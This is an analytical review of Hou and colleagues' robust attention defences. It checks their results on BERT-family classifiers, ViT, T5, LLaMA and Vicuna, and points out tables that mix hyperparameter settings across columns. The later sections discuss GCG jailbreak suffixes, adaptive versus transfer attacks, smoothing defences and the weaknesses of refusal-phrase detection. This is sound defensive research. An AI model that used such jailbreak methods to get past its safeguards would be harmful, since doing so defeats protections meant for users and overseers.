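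| Huber, K = 3, δ = 1 | 98.43 | 28.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Huber, K = 3, δ = 9 | 98.75 | 34.98 | 1.86 | 0.18 |
| MCP, K = 3, γ = 2 | 98.40 | 56.41 | 6.19 | 2.95 |
| MCP, K = 3, γ = 3 | 97.97 | 67.07 | 10.83 | 5.80 |
| MCP, K = 3, γ = 5 | 92.77 | 45.70 | 7.54 | 3.53 |
| MCP, K = 3, γ = 6 | 94.00 | 37.22 | 7.22 | 3.54 |
| MCP, K = 1, γ = 4 | 98.07 | 26.16 | 2.43 | 1.03 |
| MCP, K = 2, γ = 4 | 96.92 | 39.04 | 3.85 | 2.22 |
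| MCP, K = 3, γ = 4 | 95.79 | 65.15 | 12.65 | 6.47 |
| MCP, K = 4, γ = 4 | 94.29 | 74.72 | 27.17 | 14.64 |
| MCP, K = 5, γ = 4 | 93.43 | 76.75 | 37.56 | 23.34 |
| MCP, K = 6, γ = 4 | 92.56 | 77.39 | 43.34 | 28.94 |
| MCP, K = 7, γ = 4 | 91.89 | 76.86 | 47.01 | 31.57 |
| MCP, K = 8, γ = 4 | 91.36 | 76.16 | 47.22 | 33.40 |
| MCP, K = 9, γ = 4 | 90.76 | 75.56 | 48.11 | 33.17 |

With γ = 4, going from three rounds to eight raises robust accuracy at 8/255 from 6.47% to 33.40% and lowers clean accuracy from 95.79% to 91.36%. The model with eight rounds misclassifies 8.64% of clean images, nearly seven times the plain model's 1.26%, so the clean loss is larger than Hou and colleagues suggest when they call it slight. Whether the added robustness justifies that loss depends on how often attacks occur.

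A single round of MCP is worse than no defence at the smallest budget, with 26.16% against 34.61%. At 8/255, robust accuracy with Huber's loss stays below 0.2% for every δ, which is lower than the plain model's. At 1/255 it reaches at most 34.98%.

The steep gains after K = 3 are surprising, given that Hou and colleagues chose three rounds because the estimate converges by then. If it had converged on ViT, further rounds would have changed little. Either the estimate was still changing after three rounds, or the extra rounds made it harder for PGD to find effective perturbations but left the model no more robust.

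### The published CIFAR-10 row

The paper's row for Pro-ViT, the second row of the table, combines results from four different models in the sweep. The clean accuracy of 98.40% comes from K = 3 and γ = 2. The other three figures all come from γ = 4, with K = 6 for the 77.39%, K = 9 for the 48.11% and K = 8 for the 33.40%. The paper's table does not indicate this, so a reader would naturally conclude that Pro-ViT gains 33 points at 8/255 and loses 0.34 points of clean accuracy. The model with 98.40% clean accuracy has an accuracy of 2.95% at 8/255.

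The defence still has a substantial effect with a single setting, but an engineer has to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for it. If the limit is one point, the best choice in the sweep is K = 3 and γ = 3, which nearly doubles robust accuracy at 1/255 but reaches only 5.80% at 8/255. A limit of five points allows K = 4 and γ = 4, which reaches 14.64% at 8/255. Reaching 33.40% means losing 7.4 points of clean accuracy.

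The PGD sweep may have missed a better compromise. Hou and colleagues varied K only at γ = 4, which did slightly better than γ = 3 at the two larger budgets. Their sweep with the weaker FGSM attack covers both thresholds. There, raising K from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 3.23 points at γ = 4 but only 0.23 points at γ = 3. The tables don't show how γ = 3 with six or eight iterations would perform under PGD. Testing this is the most obvious next experiment, and it is the reason to sweep K at two thresholds.

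### Other rows that mix settings

A comparison with the sweeps shows the same practice in the other main results, but its consequences differ greatly. The last column gives a comparable row from a single setting, as far as the tables allow.

| Experiment and order of figures | Main row | One setting |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM: clean, 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 98.40, 75.85, 60.38, 54.10 | 97.75, 75.85, 60.08, 53.29 (K = 5, γ = 3) |
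| Cora-ML: 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 84.6, 75.5, 72.1, 69.0, 66.5 | 84.1, 75.7, 72.1, 69.0, 66.3 (K = 1, γ = 1) |
| AG News: clean, TextFooler, TextBugger, DeepWordBug, PWWS | 93.2, 39.2, 48.3, 51.8, 56.2 | 93.2, 37.8, 45.8, 51.8, 55.0 (K = 3, γ = 4) |
| IMDB: same order as AG News | 93.5, 22.1, 44.6, 55.5, 56.3 | 93.5, 22.1, 44.6, 63.3, 56.1 (K = 5) |
| RTE: clean, TextFooler | 63.3, 28.2 | 56.0, 28.2 (γ = 0.4) |

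Mixing settings across columns is harmless for FGSM and Cora-ML, because one setting does almost as well in every column. On AG News, the main row pairs the clean accuracy of K = 3 with the TextFooler result of K = 5. The single-setting figures come from the paper's table on adversarial training, whose starting row matches K = 3 and γ = 4 under TextFooler. The match is incomplete because the PWWS run lists a clean accuracy of 92.2%. The differences are at most 2.5 points.

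On IMDB, mixing settings understates the method's robustness. The main row's DeepWordBug figure of 55.5% comes from K = 3, whereas K = 5 would have given 63.3%. The K = 5 row may also mix values of γ. The sweep over K is reported without γ, and its K = 3 entries match γ = 4 under TextFooler but γ = 5 under the other three attacks.

Besides CIFAR-10 under PGD, RTE is the other case in which the mixing hides a real loss of accuracy. The clean accuracy of 63.3% was obtained at γ = 0.2 and the robust accuracy of 28.2% at γ = 0.4. The mismatch can be detected from the attack success rate in the same row. Since only correctly classified texts count as attempts, clean accuracy should equal robust accuracy divided by one minus the success rate. With a success rate of 49.7%, this gives 28.2/0.503, or 56.1%, which is the clean accuracy at γ = 0.4 apart from rounding. The same check works on any table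 that lists all three figures.

Choosing the best epoch for each attack has a similar effect. In the AG News table, the DeepWordBug figure for BERT with both MCP and adversarial training comes from the fourth epoch, and the TextBugger figure comes from the fifth. The figures for adversarially trained BERT with ordinary attention also come from the best epoch for each attack, so the comparison between the two remains fair.

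The main tables repeat many of the sweep figures exactly, and Hou and colleagues do not describe separate data for tuning. They therefore seem to have chosen the settings on the same examples they report results for, which favours settings that did well by chance. This can explain very little of the 27-point gain between three rounds and eight on CIFAR-10, where the standard error is about half a point if they used all 10,000 test images. On AG News, the results for the best values of δ differ by a few tenths of a point, so chance could easily have determined which value they chose.

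## Results on text and image classifiers

In a 2024 paper, Hou and colleagues put robust attention layers into trained text and image classifiers dating from 2018 to 2020, then attacked them without further training. MCP raised robust accuracy in every text comparison, by 2 to 33 percentage points, and at every attack budget on ImageNet. Huber's loss usually gave smaller gains.

### The text attacks

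DeepWordBug misspells important words, TextFooler and PWWS replace them with synonyms, and TextBugger does both. PWWS finds its synonyms in WordNet, a database of word meanings. TextFooler uses word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together (*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, 2025). In their tests, Hou and colleagues required TextFooler's substitutes to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They limited DeepWordBug to 30 character edits per text.

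All four attacks repeatedly query the defended model and keep the changes that damage its prediction. They are therefore adaptive in the basic sense, although nobody designed them to get around a robust layer.

### AG News

AG News has four topics, so guessing would score about 25%. The figures are percentages of articles classified correctly.

| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
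|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 37.5 | 43.1 |
| BERT, ℓ1 | 94.2 | 23.8 | 43.8 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
| BERT, Huber | 94.2 | 24.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| BERT, MCP | 93.2 | 39.2 | 48.3 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| ALBERT | 93.0 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 38.9 | 35.9 |
| ALBERT, MCP | 93.8 | 48.9 | 41.8 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| DistilBERT | 93.5 | 13.2 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| DistilBERT, MCP | 93.9 | 29.3 | 48.7 | 34.3 | 50.5 |
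| RoBERTa | 93.4 | 13.0 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 34.0 |
| RoBERTa, MCP | 93.7 | 24.4 | 34.3 | 45.5 | 39.4 |

In their abstract, Hou and colleagues report that robust accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose by 19.5 percentage points for BERT, 28.3 for ALBERT, 16.1 for DistilBERT and 11.4 for RoBERTa. BERT's robust accuracy doubled, but the attack still defeated the model on most articles.

Huber's loss gained 4.5 points under TextFooler and 12.0 under TextBugger, where it came close to MCP. Its results resemble those of ℓ1 under all four attacks, as expected when most value vectors lie farther than δ from the estimate.

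RoBERTa benefited least. Its gain of 1.8 points under TextBugger could be due to chance if the test used about 1,000 articles, a common sample size for such attacks. ALBERT benefited most under three of the four attacks. Hou and colleagues do not explain why, but one possible reason is that ALBERT uses the same learned matrices in every layer, so its value vectors may have a similar scale throughout and a single γ may suit all the layers.

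The apparent rise in ALBERT's clean accuracy is probably not real. For three of the attacks, the success rates in the same row imply a clean accuracy of about 92.8%, slightly below the plain model's 93.0%.

### Comparison and combination with adversarial training

Several of the competing defences on AG News add small perturbations to the word vectors during training. Three of these (FreeLB, PGD training and TA-VAT) raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler to between 36.2% and 38.0%, while BERT with MCP reached 39.2% without any training. FreeLB did better than MCP under DeepWordBug (56.1% against 51.8%) and slightly better under PWWS.

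Adversarial training, or training on altered articles, was a stronger competitor. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), Hou and colleagues used one attack to generate 1,000 altered articles and added them to the training set. They then tested the model against the same attack. Their adversarial training results therefore come from four separate models, each prepared for the attack it would face, which is an advantage a real defender would rarely have.

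The last column below gives the accuracy that BERT would reach if the separate gains from MCP and adversarial training added up in full.

| Attack | BERT | MCP | Adversarial training | Both | Full sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 19.7 | 39.2 | 42.1 | 56.8 | 61.6 |
| TextBugger | 31.7 | 48.3 | 56.1 | 60.7 | 72.7 |
| DeepWordBug | 37.5 | 51.8 | 42.4 | 61.0 | 56.7 |
| PWWS | 43.1 | 56.2 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 75.7 |

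Combining adversarial training with the robust layer gave the best results under every attack, probably because the two methods correct different errors. Adversarial training changes the learned matrices so that the model correctly labels articles with the kinds of substitution it has seen, even if the new word's value vector is not an outlier. The robust layer gives less weight to outlying value vectors, whether or not the model has seen the substitution. Some articles can be corrected by either method alone, which would explain why the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains in three of the four results.

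DeepWordBug is the exception. Adversarial training alone gained only 4.9 points against it, perhaps because a word can be misspelled in so many ways that 1,000 examples per epoch cover few of them. MCP alone gained 14.3 points, and combining the two gained more than the sum of their separate gains.

The benefit of the robust layer was also smaller after adversarial training. Under TextFooler, the MCP model led the ordinary one by 18.1 points before adversarial training and by 12.9 after five epochs. The robust layer added little against TextBugger once the model had trained on that attack's changes. The MCP model led by 14.1 points before this training and by 1.8 after one epoch, trailed by 3.6 after two, and led by 4.8 after five.

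In the combined runs, the MCP layers were in place during training, so later layers could adapt to the MCP layers' outputs. In the TextFooler run, clean accuracy rose from 93.2% to 93.9% after one epoch, which is consistent with such adaptation. Hou and colleagues do not report fine-tuning the MCP model on clean articles alone, so their results do not separate the effect of the altered examples from that of the extra training.

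### IMDB and RTE

On IMDB film reviews, the relative performance of the losses depended heavily on the attack.

| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.3 | 11.8 | 11.3 | 32.8 | 26.4 |
| BERT, Huber | 93.0 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 36.9 | 31.5 |
| BERT, MCP | 93.5 | 22.1 | 44.6 | 55.5 | 56.3 |
| Adversarial training | 93.2 | 33.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 28.7 |
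| MCP and adversarial training | 93.6 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 60.8 | 61.0 |

MCP gained 33.3 points under TextBugger, while Huber gained 2.1. Under TextFooler, MCP was 2.7 points behind Huber. That difference could be chance in a sample of 1,000 reviews, but MCP needed five rounds of reweighting to reach 22.1%. With the default three, it reached only 16.5%, well behind Huber.

On AG News, MCP had its largest lead over Huber under TextFooler and its smallest under TextBugger. The attack alone therefore does not determine which loss works better. Text length and the scale of the value vectors may also matter, but the experiments do not isolate either.

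The strongest results for plug-in use on text come from comparing MCP with adversarial training. MCP without training did better under TextBugger, DeepWordBug and PWWS, even though each adversarially trained model had been trained on the attack used to test it. Under PWWS, adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy by only 2.3 points, while MCP raised it by 29.9.

DistilBERT's gains on RTE are less convincing. Robust accuracy rose from 7.9% to 28.2% under TextFooler, from 3.6% to 14.4% under TextBugger, from 18.4% to 33.6% under DeepWordBug and from 12.3% to 24.2% under PWWS. But the attack success rates imply a clean accuracy of about 56% for the models tested against the first three attacks and 61% for the model tested against PWWS, not the published 63.3%. The plain model scored 62.5%, so the gains under the first three attacks came with a loss of about six points of clean accuracy.

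When TextFooler's word-similarity limit was 0.5, as on AG News, instead of 0.7, accuracy rose only from 4.0% to 18.1%.

### How much the attacker may change

Hou and colleagues tested ALBERT on AG News with different limits on TextFooler. The last column gives MCP's gain as a share of the accuracy the plain model lost to the attack.

| Limit on the attack | ALBERT | ALBERT, MCP | Gain | Share of loss recovered |
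|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of words | 64.7 | 67.6 | 2.9 | 10% |
| 20% of words | 49.4 | 54.2 | 4.8 | 11% |
| 30% of words | 34.5 | 49.7 | 15.2 | 26% |
| 40% of words | 25.7 | 48.9 | 23.2 | 34% |
| No limit on words | 20.6 | 48.9 | 28.3 | 39% |
| Word similarity at least 0.3 | 12.7 | 41.1 | 28.4 | 35% |
| Word similarity at least 0.7 | 40.1 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 41% |
| Word similarity at least 0.9 | 79.0 | 82.7 | 3.7 | 26% |

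The largest gain in the abstract, 28.3 points, depends on letting the attacker rewrite much of the article. When the attacker could change at most 10% of the words, or about three in a 29-word article, MCP recovered only a tenth of the lost accuracy. Accuracy with MCP stopped falling at a limit of about 30%, while the plain model's continued to drop.

This pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if the perturbed words simply acted as outliers, since a robust estimator should work best when only a small part of the data is corrupted. One explanation is that the attack starts with the words that matter most to the prediction. These words may hold a large share of the attention weight, which the robust layer does not correct.

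A substitute may also fit the context so well that its value vector is not an outlier. In an example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), a new attack on a BERT news classifier changed two of the 29 words in an item about space tourism, turning "Congress" into "Senate" and "final frontier" into "ultimate frontier". Both replacements are ordinary in such an article, so distance alone may not distinguish them from the originals.

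Stricter similarity limits reduced the gain in percentage points, mainly because the attack did less damage. The required similarity between whole sentences made little difference. At any threshold from 0.2 to 0.8, plain ALBERT scored about 18% and ALBERT with MCP about 47%.

### ImageNet

For images, Hou and colleagues attacked ViT using PGD. ImageNet photographs fall into 1,000 classes.

| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
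|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 90.7 | 30.2 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ℓ1 | 89.1 | 47.6 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| Huber | 90.6 | 51.6 | 32.7 | 15.1 | 4.3 |
| MCP | 88.6 | 65.6 | 49.1 | 23.1 | 13.0 |

MCP raised robust accuracy by 35.4 points at the smallest perturbation budget and 13.0 at the largest, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. Huber raised robust accuracy by 21.4 and 4.3 points at the same budgets, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. There is no published sweep for ImageNet, so the clean and robust figures in a row may come from different settings, as they do on CIFAR-10.

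The plain model's clean accuracy of 90.7% is surprisingly high. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) reports between 79.8% and 86.3% for eight versions of DINOv2, a newer family of vision transformers. Hou and colleagues may therefore have used a relatively easy subset of the images. A small subset would add sampling error, but not enough to explain a gain of 35 points.

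Gains this large are also unexpected because a pixel attack does not leave most patches unaltered. Small pixel changes may grow unevenly from layer to layer, so that only some patches become outliers. The attack may also have been too weak. It took seven steps of 2/255 each, so at a budget of 1/255 a single step was twice the permitted change. Each step pushed the pixels to one edge of the budget or the other, and the attack could not try values in between. The plain model faced the same attack, but it may be easier to fool with such coarse steps.

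Huber's success on ImageNet is also hard to reconcile with its results on CIFAR-10, where it gained at most 0.4 points at 1/255 under the same kind of attack. A poorly chosen δ on CIFAR-10 could explain this, but the ℓ1 results are evidence against it. ℓ1 has no threshold to set, yet it also gained much less on CIFAR-10 (1.6 points at 1/255 under FGSM) than on ImageNet (17.4 points under PGD), although the different attacks make this comparison imperfect.

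The two classifiers were trained differently, so their value vectors may be arranged differently. The number of rounds may also differ, since the CIFAR-10 tests of Huber used three and the ImageNet table doesn't list the number. Running both models with the same δ, K and attack, and counting the tokens beyond δ, would narrow down the cause.

The image experiments include no adversarially trained model. On ImageNet, the only comparison is with plain ViT, and on CIFAR-10 the compared models are undefended transformers such as DeiT and Swin. The results therefore do not show whether a robust layer can work as well as adversarial training on images, or whether combining the two improves robustness further.

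### Replications and later defences

No independent group appears to have published a replication of these results by December 2026. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which employs one of the team, lists one Scopus citation for the paper by Hou and colleagues.

The most relevant later benchmark, *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), does not include robust attention. Wang and Lin tested seven published defences and a variant of their own on several text tasks, using the whole test set where one was available. The table gives robust accuracy under the TextFooler attack on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, and the training time for RoBERTa relative to ordinary training.

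| Defence | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.59 | 7.80 | 8.57 | 1.0 |
| PGD training | 8.73 | 8.79 | 8.73 | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 8.57 | 6.43 | 10.32 | 2.6 |
| TA-VAT | 10.71 | 9.23 | 11.04 | 4.2 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.54 | 23.50 | 15.76 | 1.2 |
| Temperature scaling (TTSO++) | 43.27 | 48.93 | 56.07 | 1.1 |

The three methods that perturb word vectors gained at most about four points on BERT here, compared with 16 to 18 on AG News, so MCP matching them on AG News is less impressive than it first appears. Temperature scaling gained far more. It requires training, but added only about 10% to the training time. Nobody has compared it with a robust layer on the same task.

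During training, temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a number, here about 10, before softmax turns them into probabilities. The model then has to produce much larger scores to fit the training labels. If the finished model uses these scores undivided, its probabilities will be close to 0 or 1 and will barely change when a word is replaced. TextFooler relies on these changes to choose its words, so it can fail to find adversarial inputs that still exist. Wang and Lin cite earlier work that calls this effect an illusion of robustness. They credit temperature scaling with counteracting the illusion, but they describe no recalibration of the probabilities before the attack, so part of the gain could be illusory.

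The same doubt applies to robust attention. MCP raised the average number of TextFooler queries per article from 316 to 418 on ALBERT and from 335 to 377 on BERT. The models could have been harder to fool, or their probabilities could have given the attacker less guidance. Rescaling the probabilities before the attack would help to distinguish these explanations.

Another later defence, PuRe, is also an add-on module. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, remove the direction along which a text's token vectors vary most, after the model's last layer. If X holds the token vectors as rows and v₁ is that direction, the module computes

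X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

PuRe has no parameters of its own, but the model needs ordinary fine-tuning with it in place. Wang and colleagues report better robustness with similar clean accuracy across eight datasets. Clean accuracy fell sharply when they removed more than one direction. Unlike a robust attention layer, PuRe treats all tokens alike and does not check for outliers.

For images, Pulfer and colleagues train ten tokens on only 1,600 ImageNet images and add them to the input, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the tokens raised the robust accuracy of the base-sized DINOv2 from 0.0% to 50.0% and lowered its clean accuracy from 83.4% to 83.1%. The defence depends on keeping the tokens secret, and the attacker worked on the model without them. This makes the attack a transfer attack on the defended model, although Pulfer and colleagues call it white-box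 because the attacker knows the model's weights. An attacker who obtained the tokens could do more damage, so the 50.0% is not comparable with a result from an adaptive attack.

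## Results on large language models

Hou and colleagues also put robust layers into three larger language models without further training: T5 (770 million parameters, 2019), LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B (both early 2023). All three models are several generations old. The defence helped T5 when an attacker rewrote much of its instructions. It blocked most jailbreaks designed for the undefended Vicuna but was far less effective against those designed for the defended version.

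### T5 and altered instructions

T5 labelled sentences from film reviews (SST-2) as positive or negative. The attacker used TextFooler to change words only in the instruction that precedes each sentence. The columns give accuracy by the number of words changed.

| Model | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain T5 | 89.1 | 73.3 | 47.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 |
| ℓ1, K = 3 | 90.1 | 67.3 | 54.5 | 46.5 | 39.6 |
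| Huber, K = 3, δ = 3 | 95.0 | 64.4 | 52.5 | 43.6 | 31.7 |
| MCP, K = 4, γ = 3 | 87.1 | 71.3 | 64.4 | 63.3 | 61.4 |
| Huber-MCP, K = 3, δ = 9, γ = 15 | 89.1 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 54.5 |

With twelve words altered, MCP was 31.7 points more accurate than plain T5, and Huber only 2.0 points. The 24.8-point gain given for T5 in the paper's abstract matches the result for Huber-MCP, not MCP. With three words altered, every defended version in the table was less accurate than plain T5, and MCP had no clear lead until six words were altered.

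Guessing would score about 50% on this task. Plain T5 scores well below that, so the altered instruction must make it reverse the labels or give answers that are neither label. MCP scores 61.4%, which is better than guessing but far below its 87.1% with the original instruction.

The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 101 sentences, so each sentence counts for about one point, and a figure near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. MCP's deficit at three altered words is two sentences. Its lead at twelve is too large to come from the choice of sentences, but the choice of altered words adds variation. All the sentences share one instruction, so a single change to it can make many answers wrong at once. With Huber's loss at δ = 8, for example, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 41.6% when the attacker altered a fourth word.

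Accuracy changed erratically with the parameters. For Huber-MCP with δ = 9, raising γ from 14 to 15 lowered accuracy at three altered words from 82.2% to 62.4% but raised it at twelve from 46.5% to 54.5%. MCP's best result at twelve words, 61.4% with four rounds, also looks partly lucky, because three rounds gave 53.5% and five gave 54.5%. MCP's advantage is more secure. With three rounds, its accuracy stayed between 52.6% and 54.5% at every γ from 3 to 5, though it was only 21.8% at γ = 2 and 37.6% at γ = 6. Huber's loss did best at δ = 4, where it led plain T5 by 18.8 points at ten altered words but by only 2.0 at twelve.

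The sweeps also suggest that one threshold does not suit all of T5's layers. Huber's loss at δ = 9 still changed clean accuracy, from 89.1% to 92.1%, so some value vectors must lie more than 9 from the estimate. MCP with γ = 3 discards all such vectors, yet the model still works, so the distances are probably much smaller in other layers. A separate threshold for each layer might recover some of the clean accuracy that MCP loses.

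### LLaMA and the choice of loss

Hou and colleagues tested LLaMA on the same task under TextFooler, TextBugger and DeepWordBug. They present the results as curves, without a table of figures. The ℓ1 and MCP losses reduced accuracy too much, and the ℓ1 model collapsed under TextBugger. Huber loss performed best under TextBugger, while Huber-MCP was clearly best under DeepWordBug and slightly ahead under TextFooler. In the abstract, they report a gain of 17.8 points for LLaMA but do not specify the attack or loss.

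Losses that are not quadratic near zero change the output even without outliers, as an example with two tokens shows. Suppose a query gives the tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their value vectors are a distance of 1 apart. Ordinary attention averages the vectors with these weights, and so does Huber's loss with δ = 1, because both residuals are below the threshold. Three rounds of ℓ1 reduce the second token's weight to 16.5%, and three rounds of MCP with γ = 4 reduce it to 12%. In LLaMA, this distortion can build up over 32 layers.

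Hou and colleagues recommend MCP for BERT-sized models and Huber or Huber-MCP for 7-billion-parameter models. T5 is between the two in size. Its MCP version was the most robust under heavy attack, but with three rounds MCP lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 9 points, compared with about one point for BERT on news articles. One possible reason for the different recommendations is that this loss of accuracy grows with model size. Another is that many heads in models like LLaMA put most of their weight on the first token, whose value vector is unlike the rest.

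For a new model, measuring clean accuracy under each loss is cheap and more reliable than going by the parameter count.

### Suffixes made for the plain Vicuna

The test on the chatbot Vicuna used harmful requests, each followed by a GCG suffix. The figures are consistent with a total of about 110 requests. The first column of results below gives the attack success rate with the robust layer alone. The other columns give the rate when the layer is combined with random smoothing, a separate defence called SmoothLLM that makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each, and combines the model's replies.

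| Model | No smoothing | 1% changed | 3% changed | 5% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Vicuna | 91.8 | 71.8 | 20.9 | 0.9 |
| Huber, δ = 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Huber, δ = 0.3 | 21.8 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Huber, δ = 0.5 | 36.4 | 23.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 70.0 | 53.6 | 11.8 | 0.9 |
| Huber, δ = 2 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 21.8 | 1.8 |
| Huber, δ = 3 | 90.0 | 74.5 | 31.8 | 7.3 |

At δ = 0.1, the attack succeeded on two of about 110 requests. The defence weakened steadily as δ grew and had almost no effect at δ = 3. At the default of δ = 1, 70% of attacks still succeeded.

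The comparison favours the defended models because the attacker used plain Vicuna as the surrogate for making the suffixes. The plain model therefore faced an attack tailored to it, while the defended models faced suffixes made for a different computation. Such suffixes are fragile, and randomly changing 5% of the characters reduced their success on plain Vicuna from 91.8% to 0.9%. A robust layer with a very small δ alters the output of every head, which could be enough to break a finely tuned suffix even if the suffix tokens are not outliers.

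### Combining the layer with random smoothing

Hou and colleagues describe the robust layer and random smoothing as complementary, and the table supports this for small δ. At δ = 0.5, the attack success rate is 36.4% with the layer alone, 20.9% with smoothing alone at 3%, and 0.9% with both. At δ = 2 and above, the combination does no better than smoothing alone and sometimes looks worse. The largest gap, 31.8% for the combination against 20.9% for smoothing, is a difference of about twelve requests and could be chance.

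The robust layer also helped when smoothing used other kinds of random change. Smoothing alone was weaker when it inserted characters, leaving an attack success rate of 10.9% at a perturbation rate of 5%, and weaker still when it replaced one continuous stretch of the prompt, leaving 39.1%. Adding the layer at δ = 0.1 lowered both success rates to 0.9%. The layer needs only one run of the model, though a slower one, while smoothing needs a run for every copy of the prompt.

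Results against GCG suffixes are weak evidence of how well a defence works against other jailbreaks. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) tested a related defence, RA-LLM, which also makes randomly altered copies of the prompt. RA-LLM reduced GCG's success rate to 1%, but the rate was still 10% for AutoDAN, an automated attack that writes readable prompts, and 32% for DAN, a family of role-play prompts written by people. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a newer attack that writes fluent prompts succeeded at least 75% of the time against three reasoning models protected by SmoothLLM, a random smoothing defence. Hou and colleagues tested Vicuna only against GCG.

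### Refusal phrases and harmless prompts

Hou and colleagues detected refusals with a list of ten phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an". Tests of this kind count an attack as successful when the reply contains none of the phrases, whether or not the reply is harmful. A useless or garbled reply can therefore count as a successful attack, while a harmful reply that begins with "I'm sorry" counts as a failed one.

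The low success rate at δ = 0.1 therefore shows that the robust layer had not reduced Vicuna to gibberish, because nearly all of its replies must have contained a listed phrase. However, a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get the same score.

Distinguishing the two cases requires a test on harmless prompts, and Hou and colleagues report none for Vicuna at any δ. The LLaMA results give reason to worry, because Huber's loss weights tokens whose value vectors are more than δ from the estimate in the same proportions as ℓ1 does. If most of Vicuna's value vectors are more than 0.1 from the estimate, as seems likely, the setting that produced the 1.8% is close to the ℓ1 layer that reduced LLaMA's accuracy too much.

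The missing test is simply to run the defended Vicuna on ordinary questions at each δ and record how often it refuses and how good its answers are. RA-LLM uses a threshold to balance blocking attacks against answering harmless prompts. It rejects a prompt when the share of altered copies that the model refuses exceeds the threshold, so raising the threshold reduces mistaken refusals. For Vicuna, δ may play a similar role, but there is no way to choose its value without results on harmless prompts.

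### Suffixes made for the defended Vicuna

Hou and colleagues also ran GCG directly against the defended model, with budgets of 12 to 20 attack queries. This adaptive attack is the more informative test because a real attacker may have access to the defended model. The last column gives the average reduction in attack success over all nine budgets.

| Model | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | Average reduction |
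|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Vicuna | 61.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 84.1 | 87.4 | |
| Huber, δ = 0.3 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 72.8 | 77.7 | 78.6 | 6.0 |
| Huber, δ = 0.5 | 60.8 | 62.7 | 67.6 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Huber, δ = 0.7 | 50.7 | 60.8 | 67.4 | 74.0 | 82.4 | 9.7 |
| Best δ at each budget | 50.7 | 60.8 | 67.4 | 74.0 | 78.6 | 10.4 |

At the largest budget, the defence reduced the attack success rate only from 87.4% to 78.6%. In the transfer test at δ = 0.3, the suffixes made for the plain model succeeded 21.8% of the time, so most of the protection in that test came from the mismatch between the two models.

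The average gain of 10.4 points in the abstract combines two models, with δ = 0.7 for budgets up to 18 queries and δ = 0.3 for 19 and 20, whereas a defender has to pick one. With δ = 0.7 throughout, the average is still 9.7 points, but the gain shrinks from 12.1 points at 17 queries to 5.0 at 20. Attacks on this model need only two to four more queries to reach the success rates they have on the plain model. Attack success was still rising when the test ended, so a larger budget might have closed the gap.

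The table has no row for δ = 0.1, the setting with the best transfer result. The other rows don't show how it would have performed, because the ranking of the three settings changes with the budget.

The rows also seem to be computed from different numbers of requests. The percentages are consistent with about 207 requests for plain Vicuna, 227 for δ = 0.7, and just over 100 each for δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.5. If these counts are right, the 8.8-point difference at the largest budget has a standard error of nearly 5 points and is only marginally distinguishable from zero.

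Hou and colleagues left random smoothing out of the adaptive test because GCG relies on gradients, which cannot pass through some of the smoothing steps. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a version of smoothing that avoids this problem by changing tokens instead of characters. Every altered copy then has the same length, so an attack can average over the copies. A similar attack could test smoothing and the robust layer together.

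### Later work on language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested an M-estimator inside the attention layers of a newer language model. The closest method, from *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues, 2026), is for models that read both images and text. LLaVA-1.5-7B turns an image into 576 tokens. The method clusters these tokens and passes one from each cluster to the language model, after pulling it towards the cluster's centre to reduce noise.

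The clustering weights the Huber loss of each token's distance from its cluster centre by the token's attention score, and minimises the sum. This objective closely resembles that of a robust attention layer. However, the published procedure computes each centre as an ordinary weighted average, and because Huber loss always grows with distance, it doesn't change which centre is nearest to a token. As described, the loss can affect only the choice of starting points.

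With 16 tokens kept, the full method scored 0.271 on clean images in the question-answering benchmark MM-Vet, against 0.239 for the best competing token-selection method. When random black and white dots replaced half of the pixels, it scored 0.215 against 0.201. Rossigneux and colleagues tested random noise and other image corruptions but did not test adversarial attacks.

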